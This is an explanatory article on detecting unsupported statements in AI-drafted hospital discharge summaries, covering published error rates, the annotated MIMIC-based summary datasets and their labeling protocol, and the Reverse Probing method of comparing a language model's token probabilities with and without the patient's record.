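# Detecting unsupported statements in AI-written discharge summaries by comparing a language model's responses with and without the patient's record

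## Discharge summaries, unsupported statements and how a language model scores text

A hospital issues a discharge summary when a patient leaves. It states why the patient came in, what the staff found and did, which medicines the patient should now take, and what still has to be done. Large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time, now draft many of these summaries from the patient's notes. A draft can contain statements that the notes don't support, and these usually read as smoothly as the correct ones. One way to find them is to run a language model over the finished summary twice, once with the patient's record and once without, and see which words the record made easier to predict.

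Writing a discharge summary by hand is slow. In Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the hospital physician April Liang estimates that one summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the job often falls on one clinician, who cannot have followed every decision of the stay and has to gather the facts from admission notes, ward round entries, operation notes and test results. About 80 percent of the electronic record is free text. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single stay in a public database of intensive care records had 1,233 notes.

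Most readers of a discharge summary were not present during the hospital stay. Raghu Subramanian and Rosner, in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, list primary care physicians, clinicians in nursing facilities, consulting physicians and, increasingly, patients. These readers tend to act on what the summary contains. Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025), in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, show a model's plain-language version of a discharge report that includes "Metformin to 1000 mg", which was not in the report. Metformin lowers blood sugar, and a patient who had been taking half that amount might double the dose because of this line. In someone with failing kidneys, too high a dose can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. An invented follow-up can also do harm, because the patient may wait for a scan that nobody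 has ordered.

### AI-written summaries in hospitals

In December 2023 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic record software, began offering its customers a test version of a tool that drafts the hospital course, the narrative part of the discharge summary. Such tools are now in routine use. Physicians at the university hospital in Groningen receive drafts from Epic's tool inside the record and must review and edit them, according to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026). Stanford built its own system, MedAgentBrief, piloted it on a 24-bed unit from August 2025 and kept it in routine use until April 2026, when a similar tool from the hospital's record supplier replaced it. Roughly half of US acute care hospitals were using generative AI within the record by the end of 2025, according to *Activated, Not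 Audited* (2026), a white paper from the company Idem Labs that argues for outside evaluation of such tools. That figure covers every clinical use, not only discharge summaries.

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians in San Francisco reviewed AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which. They found 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per physician summary, counting inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations together. Individual errors were about equally harmful in the two groups.

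In a larger London evaluation, by contrast, AI drafts did better than clinicians' summaries. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a blind review by 12 doctors of summaries for 1,294 hospital stays, half drafted by AI and half written by the original clinicians. The doctors approved 92 percent of the AI drafts with only minor changes, against 70 percent of the clinicians' summaries. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) adds that 26.2 percent of the AI drafts scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect content, compared with 45.1 percent of the clinicians' summaries. These results reflect the quality of hurried human summaries as much as the model's performance, and Imperial's researchers still found incorrect information in some of the AI drafts.

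Neither comparison isolates statements without support in the record. Where researchers have tried to count those, the numbers differ widely:

- In the Stanford pilot, physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported hallucinations in 2, inaccuracies in 20 and omissions in 25.
- Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports hallucinations in 42 percent of 100 summaries by GPT-4, a model now several generations old. They were most common in the part that sets out the plan for the patient.
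- *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a count by Asgari and colleagues over 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes. Clinicians judged 1.47 percent of the sentences hallucinated, and 44 percent of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or management.
- Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) covers inpatient summaries from an Epic tool in a seven-hospital system. An automated detector flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 separate facts, but the researchers had validated that detector against physicians on only five summaries.

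The rates differ partly because some are counted per sentence and others per summary. If 1.47 percent of sentences are wrong and the errors fall independently, a summary of 30 sentences has about a 36 percent chance of containing at least one error, which is not far from Kornblith's rate per summary. The studies also use different models, documents and definitions of hallucination, so no single figure from this list would be a safe estimate for a hospital's own tool.

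It also matters whether the evaluators could see the record. In Groningen, clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries and noted no hallucinated or implausible content in the AI versions. But they didn't have the full record, so they could notice an invented fact only if it looked odd. Both reviewers trusted the AI summary in 85.3 percent of cases and the physician's in 95.5 percent.

Clinician review is the usual safeguard, and there is some evidence on how well it works under time pressure. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, gave resident physicians ten minutes with a patient's record and three minutes to edit each hospital course. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. They found the physician-written text freer of confabulations (invented or erroneous entries) in 26 percent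 of 200 evaluations, the AI-written text freer in 9.5 percent, and no difference in the rest. Most differences were slight. The tool ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Epic has since added citations that link facts in a draft to the notes. Even so, three minutes of editing left errors in place, which is a reason to want software that points the reviewer to particular words.

### Unsupported, contradicted and false

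"Hallucination" covers several different faults, and a detector that compares a summary with a record can find only some of them.

A statement is unsupported when the record neither contains nor implies it. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines hallucination in discharge instructions similarly. In an example from Das and colleagues, a model described a patient as 45 years old although the discharge report gave no age. A statement is contradicted when the record rules it out. Another model in the same comparison wrote that the patient had received antibiotics for 24 hours, when the staff had watched him for more than 24 hours without antibiotics.

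An unsupported statement can be true, because truth depends on what happened to the patient and not on what somebody wrote down. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) reproduces the case of a patient admitted with double vision, whose doctor-written summary includes advice to continue a home dose of metoprolol, a heart drug, and simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. The source record is the Brief Hospital Course, the section in which clinicians describe the stay for other clinicians, and the excerpt shown mentions neither drug. Medical experts marked an unsupported medication in the summary. Yet the patient may well have taken both drugs for years, since hospital notes usually list home medicines in another section. Conversely, when the record contains a wrong diagnosis, a summary that repeats it is supported but false, and comparing the summary with that record will not reveal the mistake.

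Clinical inference makes the line between supported and unsupported statements less clear. If the record lists insulin and the summary mentions diabetes, a strict reader could call the diagnosis unsupported, though most clinicians would call it obvious. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference is not fabrication and that studies with strict grounding rules have tended to ignore the difference. Any count of unsupported statements therefore depends on how much inference the annotators allowed.

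A word-by-word check cannot detect omissions, because a missing fact leaves no word to examine. Stanford's physicians reported omissions far more often than hallucinations, and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* suggests that omissions may be the larger threat to the usefulness of AI summaries. The same evaluation also includes a summary that described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". A word-level detector should catch this kind of error, where one word is wrong in an otherwise correct sentence.

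### How a language model scores text

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means that the token fits better as the next one. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

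Take the unfinished sentence "Take one tablet twice a" and an imaginary model that knows only four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Raw score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 4 | 54.60 | 0.831 |
| week | 2 | 7.39 | 0.112 |
| month | 1 | 2.72 | 0.041 |
| year | 0 | 1.00 | 0.015 |

Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of the probability, which here is −0.19 for "day" and −2.19 for "week". A value near zero means that the model expected the token. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. In this example it is about 0.60. It would be 1.39 if four tokens were equally likely and 0 if the model were completely certain.

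The model computes raw scores through a stack of layers, each of which performs calculations on the output of the layer below. The largest models that Xiao and colleagues tested have 80 layers. After each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token position. It computes the raw scores for the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position. Within each layer, a step called attention brings in information from other positions. It assigns each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. At the final "a" of the example, "tablet" and "twice" might receive much of the weight. A frozen model is one whose learned parameters stay fixed during use.

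A language model writes text one token at a time, adding each token to the input and computing again before it chooses the next. Scoring existing text is much faster because a program can feed in the whole text at once and read, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. This is called teacher forcing, after the training method in which the correct text, rather than the model's own guess, supplies the next input.

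Suppose the finished summary contains "Take one tablet twice a week". The imaginary model gives "day" a higher probability than "week", but the text stays as written. The program records the probability of "week", 0.112, and the model makes its next prediction from "Take one tablet twice a week".

Causal masking limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones, so the model predicts "week" only from "Take one tablet twice a", even though "week" is already in its input. Because the text is complete, the computer doesn't have to wait for the model to choose one word before processing the next. It can process all positions in parallel, and one pass gives a probability for every token in the summary. A longer summary takes more computation but still only one pass.

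A drawback of teacher forcing is that the model sees only the text before each word. Older models such as BERT can hide a word and predict it from the text on both sides, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that teacher forcing only imitates this. Its practical advantage is that it works on text from any source. The frozen model that processes the summary, called the reader model, need not be the model that wrote it, and the summary can also be written by a doctor. This matters in hospitals whose drafting tool runs on a supplier's model, because outsiders generally cannot inspect that model's hidden states.

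A low probability alone does not show that a word is unsupported. After "continue your home dose of", dozens of drugs could follow, so "metoprolol" will get a low probability whether or not the patient takes it. The two-pass comparison therefore scores the same summary twice, once with the source record before it and once without. If the record mentions metoprolol, the word's probability should be much higher in the pass that includes the record. If the record contains nothing related to the drug, the two probabilities should be much closer. Xiao and colleagues based Reverse Probing, published in May 2026, on this comparison. They measure what changes at each token when the record is included, combine those differences with other signals from inside the frozen model, and train a classifier on expert-annotated summaries to estimate which tokens are unsupported.

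## The annotated summaries that define an unsupported span

The classifier in Reverse Probing learns from summaries in which people have marked the unsupported words, so what it can learn to find depends on who marked them and by what rules. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two annotators mark 286 spans in 100 doctor-written summaries (Hallucinations-MIMIC-DI) and 114 in 100 machine-written ones (Hallucinations-Generated-DI). Xiao and colleagues use both sets and know of no other public clinical summaries with unsupported facts marked at the word level.

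Detection was a secondary question in the 2024 study by Hegselmann and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know whether a language model trained on summaries without unsupported facts invents fewer of them, which explains the unusual make-up of the second set.

### Two sets of 100 summaries

Both sets start from MIMIC-IV-Note, a research database of 331,793 de-identified notes from a Boston hospital. The researchers used the Brief Hospital Course (BHC) section of the notes as the source record and the discharge instructions section as the patient summary. The instructions tell the patient in plain language what happened and what to do next. Xiao and colleagues call the instructions a "discharge summary", but the instructions are only the part addressed to the patient. Neither set tests a detector on the sections that clinicians write for each other.

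The researchers first removed greetings, good wishes, general closing instructions and standard templates, which left 100,175 pairs of BHC and summary. To limit the annotators' reading, they then kept only pairs with a BHC of at most 4,000 characters (roughly 700 words) and a summary of at least 600 characters. They drew the 100 doctor-written summaries at random from the remaining 26,178 pairs. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries*, the data's release on the medical repository PhysioNet, that the selection may not represent all of the hospital's notes. It excludes any stay that took more than 4,000 characters to describe, and these were presumably the complicated ones.

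For the machine-written set, the researchers had five model set-ups summarize each of 20 other BHCs. Two set-ups used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on a small set of examples. One version was trained on 100 original doctor-written summaries, and the other on copies in which the researchers had removed or replaced the unsupported spans. The other three set-ups used GPT-4 with different examples in the prompt.

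| Set-up | Unsupported spans in 20 summaries | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on 100 original summaries | 52 | 98 |
| Llama 2, trained on 100 cleaned summaries | 31 | 96 |
| GPT-4, five original examples | 14 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned examples | 8 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 9 | 165 |

Llama 2, which is now several generations old, produced 83 of the 114 spans. A detector trained on this set therefore learns mostly from that model's mistakes. The set also covers only 20 patients, so a random split can put summaries of the same patient into both the training and the test data.

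### Eleven labels

The annotators followed a protocol that Hegselmann and colleagues adapted from work by Craig Thomson and Ehud Reiter on errors in computer-written text. Each span is the shortest run of consecutive words that specifies the error. As a rule of thumb, it is the part that someone would have to replace to correct the sentence. Each span holds only one error, so two drugs that the patient never received make two spans.

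The length of a span depends on the record as well as the summary. The protocol gives the example "After the surgery, we transitioned you to oral oxycodone". If the BHC mentions no change of medication, the span runs from "transitioned" to the end of the sentence. If it mentions a change to another medication, the span is only "oral oxycodone", or only "oxycodone" if the other medication was also oral.

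Every span gets one of eleven labels. The examples below come from the protocol.

| Label | Example | Doctor-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | a broken collarbone that the BHC doesn't mention | 52 | 27 |
| Unsupported procedure | a filter placed in a vein | 19 | 4 |
| Unsupported medication | a 5 mg dose where the BHC gives none | 34 | 10 |
| Unsupported time | a sling "for the next 6 weeks" | 35 | 2 |
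| Unsupported location | a suspected clot in the "right" leg, side not recorded | 29 | 12 |
| Unsupported number | a fracture of the "second" metacarpal, bone not specified | 7 | 3 |
| Unsupported name | a named hospital service that the BHC doesn't mention | 18 | 5 |
| Unsupported word | going home with a "drain" in place | 76 | 44 |
| Unsupported other | anything that fits none of the above | 1 | 0 |
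| Contradicted fact | a pacemaker rate of 50 where the BHC has 40 | 15 | 7 |
| Incorrect fact | permission to drive after a seizure | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 286 | 114 |

"Unsupported word" is the most common label in both sets, partly because the annotators also used it when one span mixed several kinds of error, such as a laboratory test and a bleeding risk that were both absent from the BHC. The label applies to 23 of GPT-4's 31 spans and 21 of Llama 2's 83.

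The count of contradictions is probably too low. In one of the protocol's examples, a summary tells the patient that an ultrasound showed no blood clots in the leg when it had shown one. That contradicts the record, but the protocol lists it under unsupported conditions. This labeling doesn't affect Reverse Probing's results, because the averages Xiao and colleagues report, 2.86 and 1.14 spans per summary, cover all eleven labels. Their detector therefore has to find both contradicted and unsupported statements.

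Some spans are a single adjective. In the researchers' invented example, Llama 2 wrote that the patient had "a mild pneumonia". The record supported "pneumonia" but not "mild", so only "mild" counts as an error. With spans this short, unsupported tokens are rare. Xiao and colleagues put them at 7.33 percent of all tokens in the doctor-written set and 2.05 percent in the machine-written set. The machine-written summaries average about 134 words, or some 170 tokens, so a typical one contains three or four unsupported tokens. A program that never flagged anything would classify about 98 percent of the tokens in that set correctly. If it flagged tokens at random, about 98 percent of its flags would be wrong.

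### The Brief Hospital Course as the only truth

Thomson and Reiter let annotators look facts up on the internet, but Hegselmann and colleagues told theirs to treat the BHC as the only source of truth about the patient, because they couldn't expect anyone to read every note and table from a hospital stay. Across the full collection of 100,175 pairs, the BHC averages 552 words, compared with 2,089 for all the text before the discharge instructions.

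As a result, a true statement from another section counts as unsupported, as probably happened with the advice on metoprolol and simvastatin. The researchers say that "hallucinations" in doctor-written summaries usually should not count as errors. A doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, draw on another part of the record, or describe a plan that changed just before the patient left. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a study of 200 hospital admissions, gives a similar warning about its own labels.

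The two sets therefore measure different things. Only the machine-written summaries were written from the BHC, although Xiao and colleagues describe all the summaries that way. The models saw only the BHC, so anything they added about the patient was a guess, even if it was right. The doctors had met the patient and could open the whole record, which is one reason their summaries have two and a half times as many marked spans. The higher count doesn't show that doctors invent more than language models do. Good results on the doctor-written set show that a detector can find information from outside the BHC, but not that it finds inventions equally well. The machine-written set tests that more directly.

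The protocol's other main rule is that general medical knowledge and advice are acceptable even when they don't appear in the BHC. For example, "Please take your medications as prescribed" is not an error, and neither is advice to call a doctor if symptoms get worse.

This ruling needed much interpretation, and the researchers added clarifications as they went. They counted what a doctor would know as general knowledge. If the BHC reports a drug-eluting stent (a small tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine), the summary may say that the patient will receive two blood-thinning drugs. It may mention pain if the BHC describes a severe injury. It may also say that neurology evaluated a brain-wave recording, since neurologists commonly do, but naming the "Neuro Epilepsy Service" would be an error unless the BHC does.

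Some of these distinctions are subtle. If the BHC gives Plavix 75 mg, a common daily dose, the summary is allowed to tell the patient to take it daily. But if the BHC mentions amitriptyline without a dosing interval, the word "daily" counts as an unsupported medication detail. A detector has to reproduce such distinctions to score well, whether or not a clinician would care about them.

### How far the annotators agreed

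The annotators were two co-authors of the paper, both German medical students in their sixth and final year. They had passed their second state examination and were working in a hospital. After practising on twelve examples, they each labelled every summary independently, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. For the machine-written set, the researchers shuffled each patient's five summaries so that the annotators couldn't tell which model wrote each one. Each annotator spent about 18 minutes on a doctor-written summary and 12 minutes on a machine-written one.

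Despite this care, the two annotators often marked different spans. The average doctor-written summary had 2.86 spans in the final annotations, and both annotators had found 1.55 of them before the discussion. For the machine-written summaries, both had found 0.67 of 1.14. Across all the doctor-written summaries, both annotators found 155 spans, and one annotator found another 131 that the other then accepted. During the discussion they also removed 37 of the first annotator's marks and 43 of the second's. Where both had marked the same error, they had labeled it differently in about a third of cases.

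The two annotators agreed more on how many errors there were than on where the errors were. Hegselmann and colleagues measured agreement on the number of marks per summary with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It was 0.629 for the doctor-written set and 0.826 for the machine-written set. They also computed an F1 score for the overlap between the two annotators' spans, which matters more for a detector that works word by word. Identical marks would score 1, and the scores were 0.479 for the doctor-written set and 0.440 for the machine-written set.

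These figures limit what any detector's score can mean. In the doctor-written set, the first annotator found 71 percent of the spans in the final labels and the second found 84 percent. About 15 percent of each annotator's marks were left out of the final labels. The comparison favors the annotators because they decided the final labels themselves. A program doesn't have that advantage, but GPT-4's best F1 on the same summaries, about 0.20, was so far below the annotators' overlap that label noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

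The counts also give a rough estimate of how many spans both annotators missed, by the method biologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The first annotator found 202 of the final spans, the second found 239, and 155 were common to both. If they searched independently and every span was equally easy to spot, the true total would be 202 × 239 / 155, or about 311, which is 25 more than the 286 in the data. Both annotators are more likely to miss subtle errors, so the true total is probably higher. A perfect detector would also flag those 25 spans, but they would be scored as false alarms. Its measured precision, the share of its flags counted as correct, would then be 92 percent instead of 100.

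Disagreement about where a span begins and ends also lowers a detector's score. If the label covers "transitioned you to oral oxycodone" and the detector flags only "oxycodone", it has found the error, but token-by-token scoring counts the other words as misses.

Noise in the training labels is harder to assess. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), nobody has systematically studied how it affects hallucination detectors. The paper cites a study of text classification in which BERT coped well with random labelling errors but poorly with errors that depended on the example. Those example-dependent errors came from automatic labelling, but the errors of tired or uncertain annotators probably depend on the example too, since people disagree most about difficult sentences. A trained classifier can also pick up the annotators' habits, which raises its score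 on their labels without making it better at finding mistakes.

### Disputes over labels and clinical inference

Missing labels were a large problem in RAGTruth, a better-known benchmark of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported parts marked. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a second team re-examined 408 of these answers and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues re-annotated 2,675 answers themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. There is no sign of a tenfold gap in the discharge data, where two people read every summary and compared their annotations. But RAGTruth was widely used even though its missing labels lowered the scores of detectors that correctly flagged unmarked spans.

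Another dispute is over what the labels should measure. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference text doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or is specific and false. The metoprolol advice counts as hallucinated under reference faithfulness, but not under factual correctness if the patient really took the drug.

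Judging answers by faithfulness instead of factual correctness can change the results a lot. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. With a prompt based on faithfulness, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers and missed 4 incorrect ones. With a prompt based on factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47. The researchers note that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries, but their point still applies to the discharge data because its labels show whether the BHC supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

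In medicine, the argument is mostly about inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, from the software vendor Augnito, tested a language model as a judge of clinical notes written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. When the judge counted only explicit statements as support, it labeled an average of 35.2 percent of claims as hallucinated. The rate fell to 9.1 percent after the researchers told it to accept reasonable medical inference and gave it access to a medical knowledge base. Human annotators labeled 10.4 percent of claims as hallucinated.

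The close match with the human rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two averages can agree even when the judge and the humans flag different claims. The more lenient judge also accepted a suggestion to consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persisted, as standard care, although the doctor in the conversation had never mentioned it. In discharge instructions, such a referral could be an invented follow-up.

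Others use stricter definitions. *CARE* (2026) uses a rubric for hospital-course summaries that allows paraphrase and compression only if they add no clinical facts. Read strictly, this would rule out the two blood-thinning drugs after a stent. Yu and colleagues count a statement as unfaithful if the supplied documents don't support it, even when it is correct general knowledge. The protocol behind the discharge data falls between these positions and Augnito's. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge in the PhysioNet release that other projects may define hallucination differently.

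One way to avoid the dispute is to label inferences separately. *MedHal* (2025), which reuses the machine-written discharge summaries as a test set, also describes a collection of notes in which clinical experts sorted statements into hallucination, inference, misunderstanding and no factual error. With labels like these, a researcher can score the same detector under a strict rule and a lenient one. This isn't possible with the discharge summaries, because the annotators left the inferences they accepted unmarked. Applying a stricter rule would mean reading all 200 summaries again.

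## Reading the summary twice, with and without the record

The two-pass comparison needs two inputs that end in the same text: the source record followed by the patient summary, and the summary alone.

### Two inputs and three distributions

The tokenizer must split the summary into the same tokens in both inputs, so that each token in one matches a token in the other. Suppose the record takes up 900 tokens. Ignoring the start marker in each input, token 50 of the summary is at position 950 in the input with the record and at position 50 in the input without it. The model predicts each token at the position before it, so the program reads the predictions for token 50 at positions 949 and 49.

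At each position, the model produces a probability distribution over every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 170-token summary yields 8.5 million probabilities per pass. The distribution is p in the pass with the record and p⁻ in the pass without it. Both depend on all the summary text before that position. The token that actually comes next in the summary, t, has probability p(t) with the record and p⁻(t) without it.

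The first version of the paper by Xiao and colleagues described replacing one token at a time with a placeholder and having the model fill it in. This would take 340 passes for a summary of 170 tokens. The revised version uses teacher forcing and needs two passes.

Xiao and colleagues also use a third distribution, p⁰, which they compute from a context containing only the beginning-of-sequence token, the marker that opens an input. It is meant to capture what the model would predict if it knew nothing about the patient. Because this context never changes, p⁰ is the same at every position of every summary and can be computed once for each reader model. It is also an odd baseline for words in the middle of a sentence, because it gives the probability that a text begins with a certain token, which is very low for a word like "metoprolol".

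### What the record does to a single word

The simplest comparison is the change in probability, p(t) − p⁻(t). The log-probability gain is the same comparison on a logarithmic scale:

gain = ln p(t) − ln p⁻(t) = ln [p(t) / p⁻(t)]

The gain depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.03 counts as much as a rise from 0.02 to 0.60, because both are thirtyfold. A positive gain means the record made the word easier to predict. A gain near zero means the record made little difference, and a negative gain means it made the word harder to predict.

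Xiao and colleagues call this quantity pointwise mutual information, or PMI. The PMI of two events is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of one event given the other divided by its probability alone. Here the two events are the token and the record, and both probabilities also take the earlier summary text as given. The gain is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) interpret the same difference as the number of nats that a source text saves when a program compresses a document.

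The record for the patient with double vision includes "Artificial tears prescribed", and the summary recommends artificial tears. The summary also mentions a "home dose of metoprolol", which the record does not support. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each entry counts as one token for simplicity.

| Word in the summary | Without record, p⁻(t) | With record, p(t) | Change in probability | Log-probability gain | Normalized gain |
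|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "artificial tears" | 0.02 | 0.60 | +0.58 | +3.40 | +6.66 |
| "metoprolol" | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| "of", after "home dose" | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.12 |

Without the record, many treatments could follow "Ophthalmology recommended", so "artificial tears" has a probability of only 0.02. The record raises this thirtyfold, a gain of ln 30, or 3.40, in log probability. Nothing in the record supports "metoprolol", and its probability falls slightly as other words become more likely. The word "of" has nearly the same probability in both readings because the phrase already determines it.

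The gains for "metoprolol" and "of" are both close to zero, although "metoprolol" is an unsupported drug and "of" is harmless. A cut-off that flagged every word with a gain near or below zero would flag both. Their values of p(t) differ much more, at 0.04 for "metoprolol" and 0.91 for "of", which is one reason to give a classifier p(t) as well as the gain.

A drug name often consists of several tokens. Their gains add up to the gain of the whole name, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. These gains can be very uneven. Once the first token of "metoprolol" is in place, the model can predict the remaining tokens with or without the record, so their gains will be near zero even when the first token's gain is large.

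Rounding can also produce very small gains. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives an example with eleven possible tokens, where the first has a raw score of 128.5 and the others have 128. The first token's probability is about 0.142, but it falls to 0.091 if the computer rounds the token's score down to 128. This changes the logarithm of the probability by −0.44, twice the drop for "metoprolol" in the table. Scores that large are extreme, but a gain of −0.22 at one token is still weak evidence by itself.

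#### Normalized gain, rank and the third distribution

The normalized gain divides the gain by −ln p(t), the surprise that remains when the model has the record:

normalized gain = [ln p(t) − ln p⁻(t)] / [−ln p(t)]

Standard normalized PMI divides by the negative logarithm of the joint probability, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Xiao and colleagues use p(t) instead because the joint probability is not available here. Their feature list still gives the range as −1 to 1, but only the lower limit holds. Their formula equals ln p⁻(t) / ln p(t) − 1, which has no upper limit, and "artificial tears" scores 6.66.

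The normalization also inflates the scores of words that were easy to predict even without the record. If the record raises a word's probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the gain is only 0.009, but the normalized gain is about 9.0. That is higher than the value for "artificial tears", where the record supplied the word. Sorting a summary by normalized gain would therefore mix stock phrases with the best-supported facts. A classifier can compensate for this if it also has p(t).

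Rank change measures how far the token moves between the two passes when all candidates are ordered by probability. A token with probability 0.60 must rank first, since no other token can have more than 0.40, but one with probability 0.02 could rank anywhere from first to about fiftieth, depending on how the remaining probability is distributed. Rank is less sensitive than the gain to small changes in probability, but it can jump many places when candidates are nearly tied.

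Several other features compare p(t) with p⁰(t), the probability from the almost empty context. One is the ratio p(t) / p⁰(t), which Xiao and colleagues treat as a risk signal when it is near 1, because the model would then be relying on its general expectations. If "metoprolol" has a probability of 0.00001 as the first word of a text and 0.04 after the record and the preceding words, the ratio is 4,000. Yet most of that rise comes from the words "continue your home dose of" and none from the record. Because this ratio combines the effects of the preceding words and the record, p(t) / p⁻(t) measures the record's effect more cleanly.

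Names of chemicals, including drugs, tend to have higher raw gains than other medical terms. To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues also adjust the gain within each type of term, so that they compare a drug name with other drug names.

### What the record does to the whole distribution

The gain measures only how the record changes the model's prediction for the word in the summary. Other measures describe how the record changes the model's predictions as a whole, including those for words that the summary doesn't contain.

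The entropy change is H − H⁻, where H is the entropy, or spread, of p and H⁻ is the entropy of p⁻. A negative value means the record narrowed the model's choices. Xiao and colleagues also include H⁻ − H, the same number with the opposite sign, as the information gain from the record.

With the third distribution, whose entropy is H⁰, they split the total reduction in entropy into two parts:

H⁰ − H = (H⁰ − H⁻) + (H⁻ − H)

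The first term on the right is the reduction due to the summary up to that point. The second is the further reduction due to the record, and dividing it by the total reduction gives the record's share. The following numbers are also invented, and H⁰ is 7.0 nats throughout.

| Word in the summary | H⁻, without record | H, with record | Reduction from surrounding text | Reduction from record | Record's share |
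|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "artificial tears" | 4.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 45% |
| "metoprolol" | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.80 | 0.10 | 3% |
| "of" | 0.50 | 0.47 | 6.50 | 0.03 | 0.5% |

The split distinguishes two reasons for a confident prediction. The model's prediction is confident at "of" because of the phrase, and fairly confident at "artificial tears" because of the record. Its prediction is not confident at all at "metoprolol", since neither the phrase nor the record narrows the choice to one drug.

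The parts are not true percentages, because they can be negative or exceed 100 percent. Extra context lowers entropy on average, but it can raise it at a particular position. If a record lists six possible diagnoses where the model had assigned most of the probability to one, H is larger than H⁻ and the record's share is negative. The surrounding text can also make the next word less certain than the first word of a text, so that H⁻ is larger than H⁰. If H⁰ is 7.0, H⁻ is 7.5 and H is 3.0, the record's share is 113 percent. When the total reduction is close to zero, the share can take almost any value.

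A larger problem is that entropy does not depend on which word the summary contains. Xiao and colleagues interpret a positive information gain as a sign that the token is more confidently supported. Suppose the record had listed another heart drug, atenolol, as the patient's home medicine. After "home dose of", the record might raise the probability of "atenolol" from 0.05 to 0.85 and lower that of "metoprolol" from 0.05 to 0.01. Entropy would fall from 4.2 to about 0.9, a large information gain, even though the summary's "metoprolol" would now be wrong. The log-probability gain of "metoprolol" would be ln 0.2, or −1.61, correctly showing that the record makes the word less likely. Entropy change is therefore more useful together with the log-probability gain than alone.

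#### Divergence between the two distributions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For every token v in the vocabulary, it takes the log-probability gain of that token and weights it by p(v):

KL(p‖p⁻) = sum over v of p(v) × ln [p(v) / p⁻(v)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average gain over all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities when the model has the record. It is zero when the distributions with and without the record, p and p⁻, are identical, and positive otherwise. Swapping p and p⁻ generally gives a different value.

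For "artificial tears", a rough calculation treats all other words as a single alternative. The probabilities are then 0.60 and 0.40 with the record, and 0.02 and 0.98 without it. The divergence is 0.60 × ln 30 + 0.40 × ln (0.40/0.98), which is 1.68 nats. Grouping the other words can only lower the result, so the full value is at least this large.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two distributions alike. It averages them to get m, then takes half of KL(p‖m) plus half of KL(p⁻‖m). It can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so a few extreme positions don't dominate. In the same rough calculation, the divergence for "artificial tears" is 0.23.

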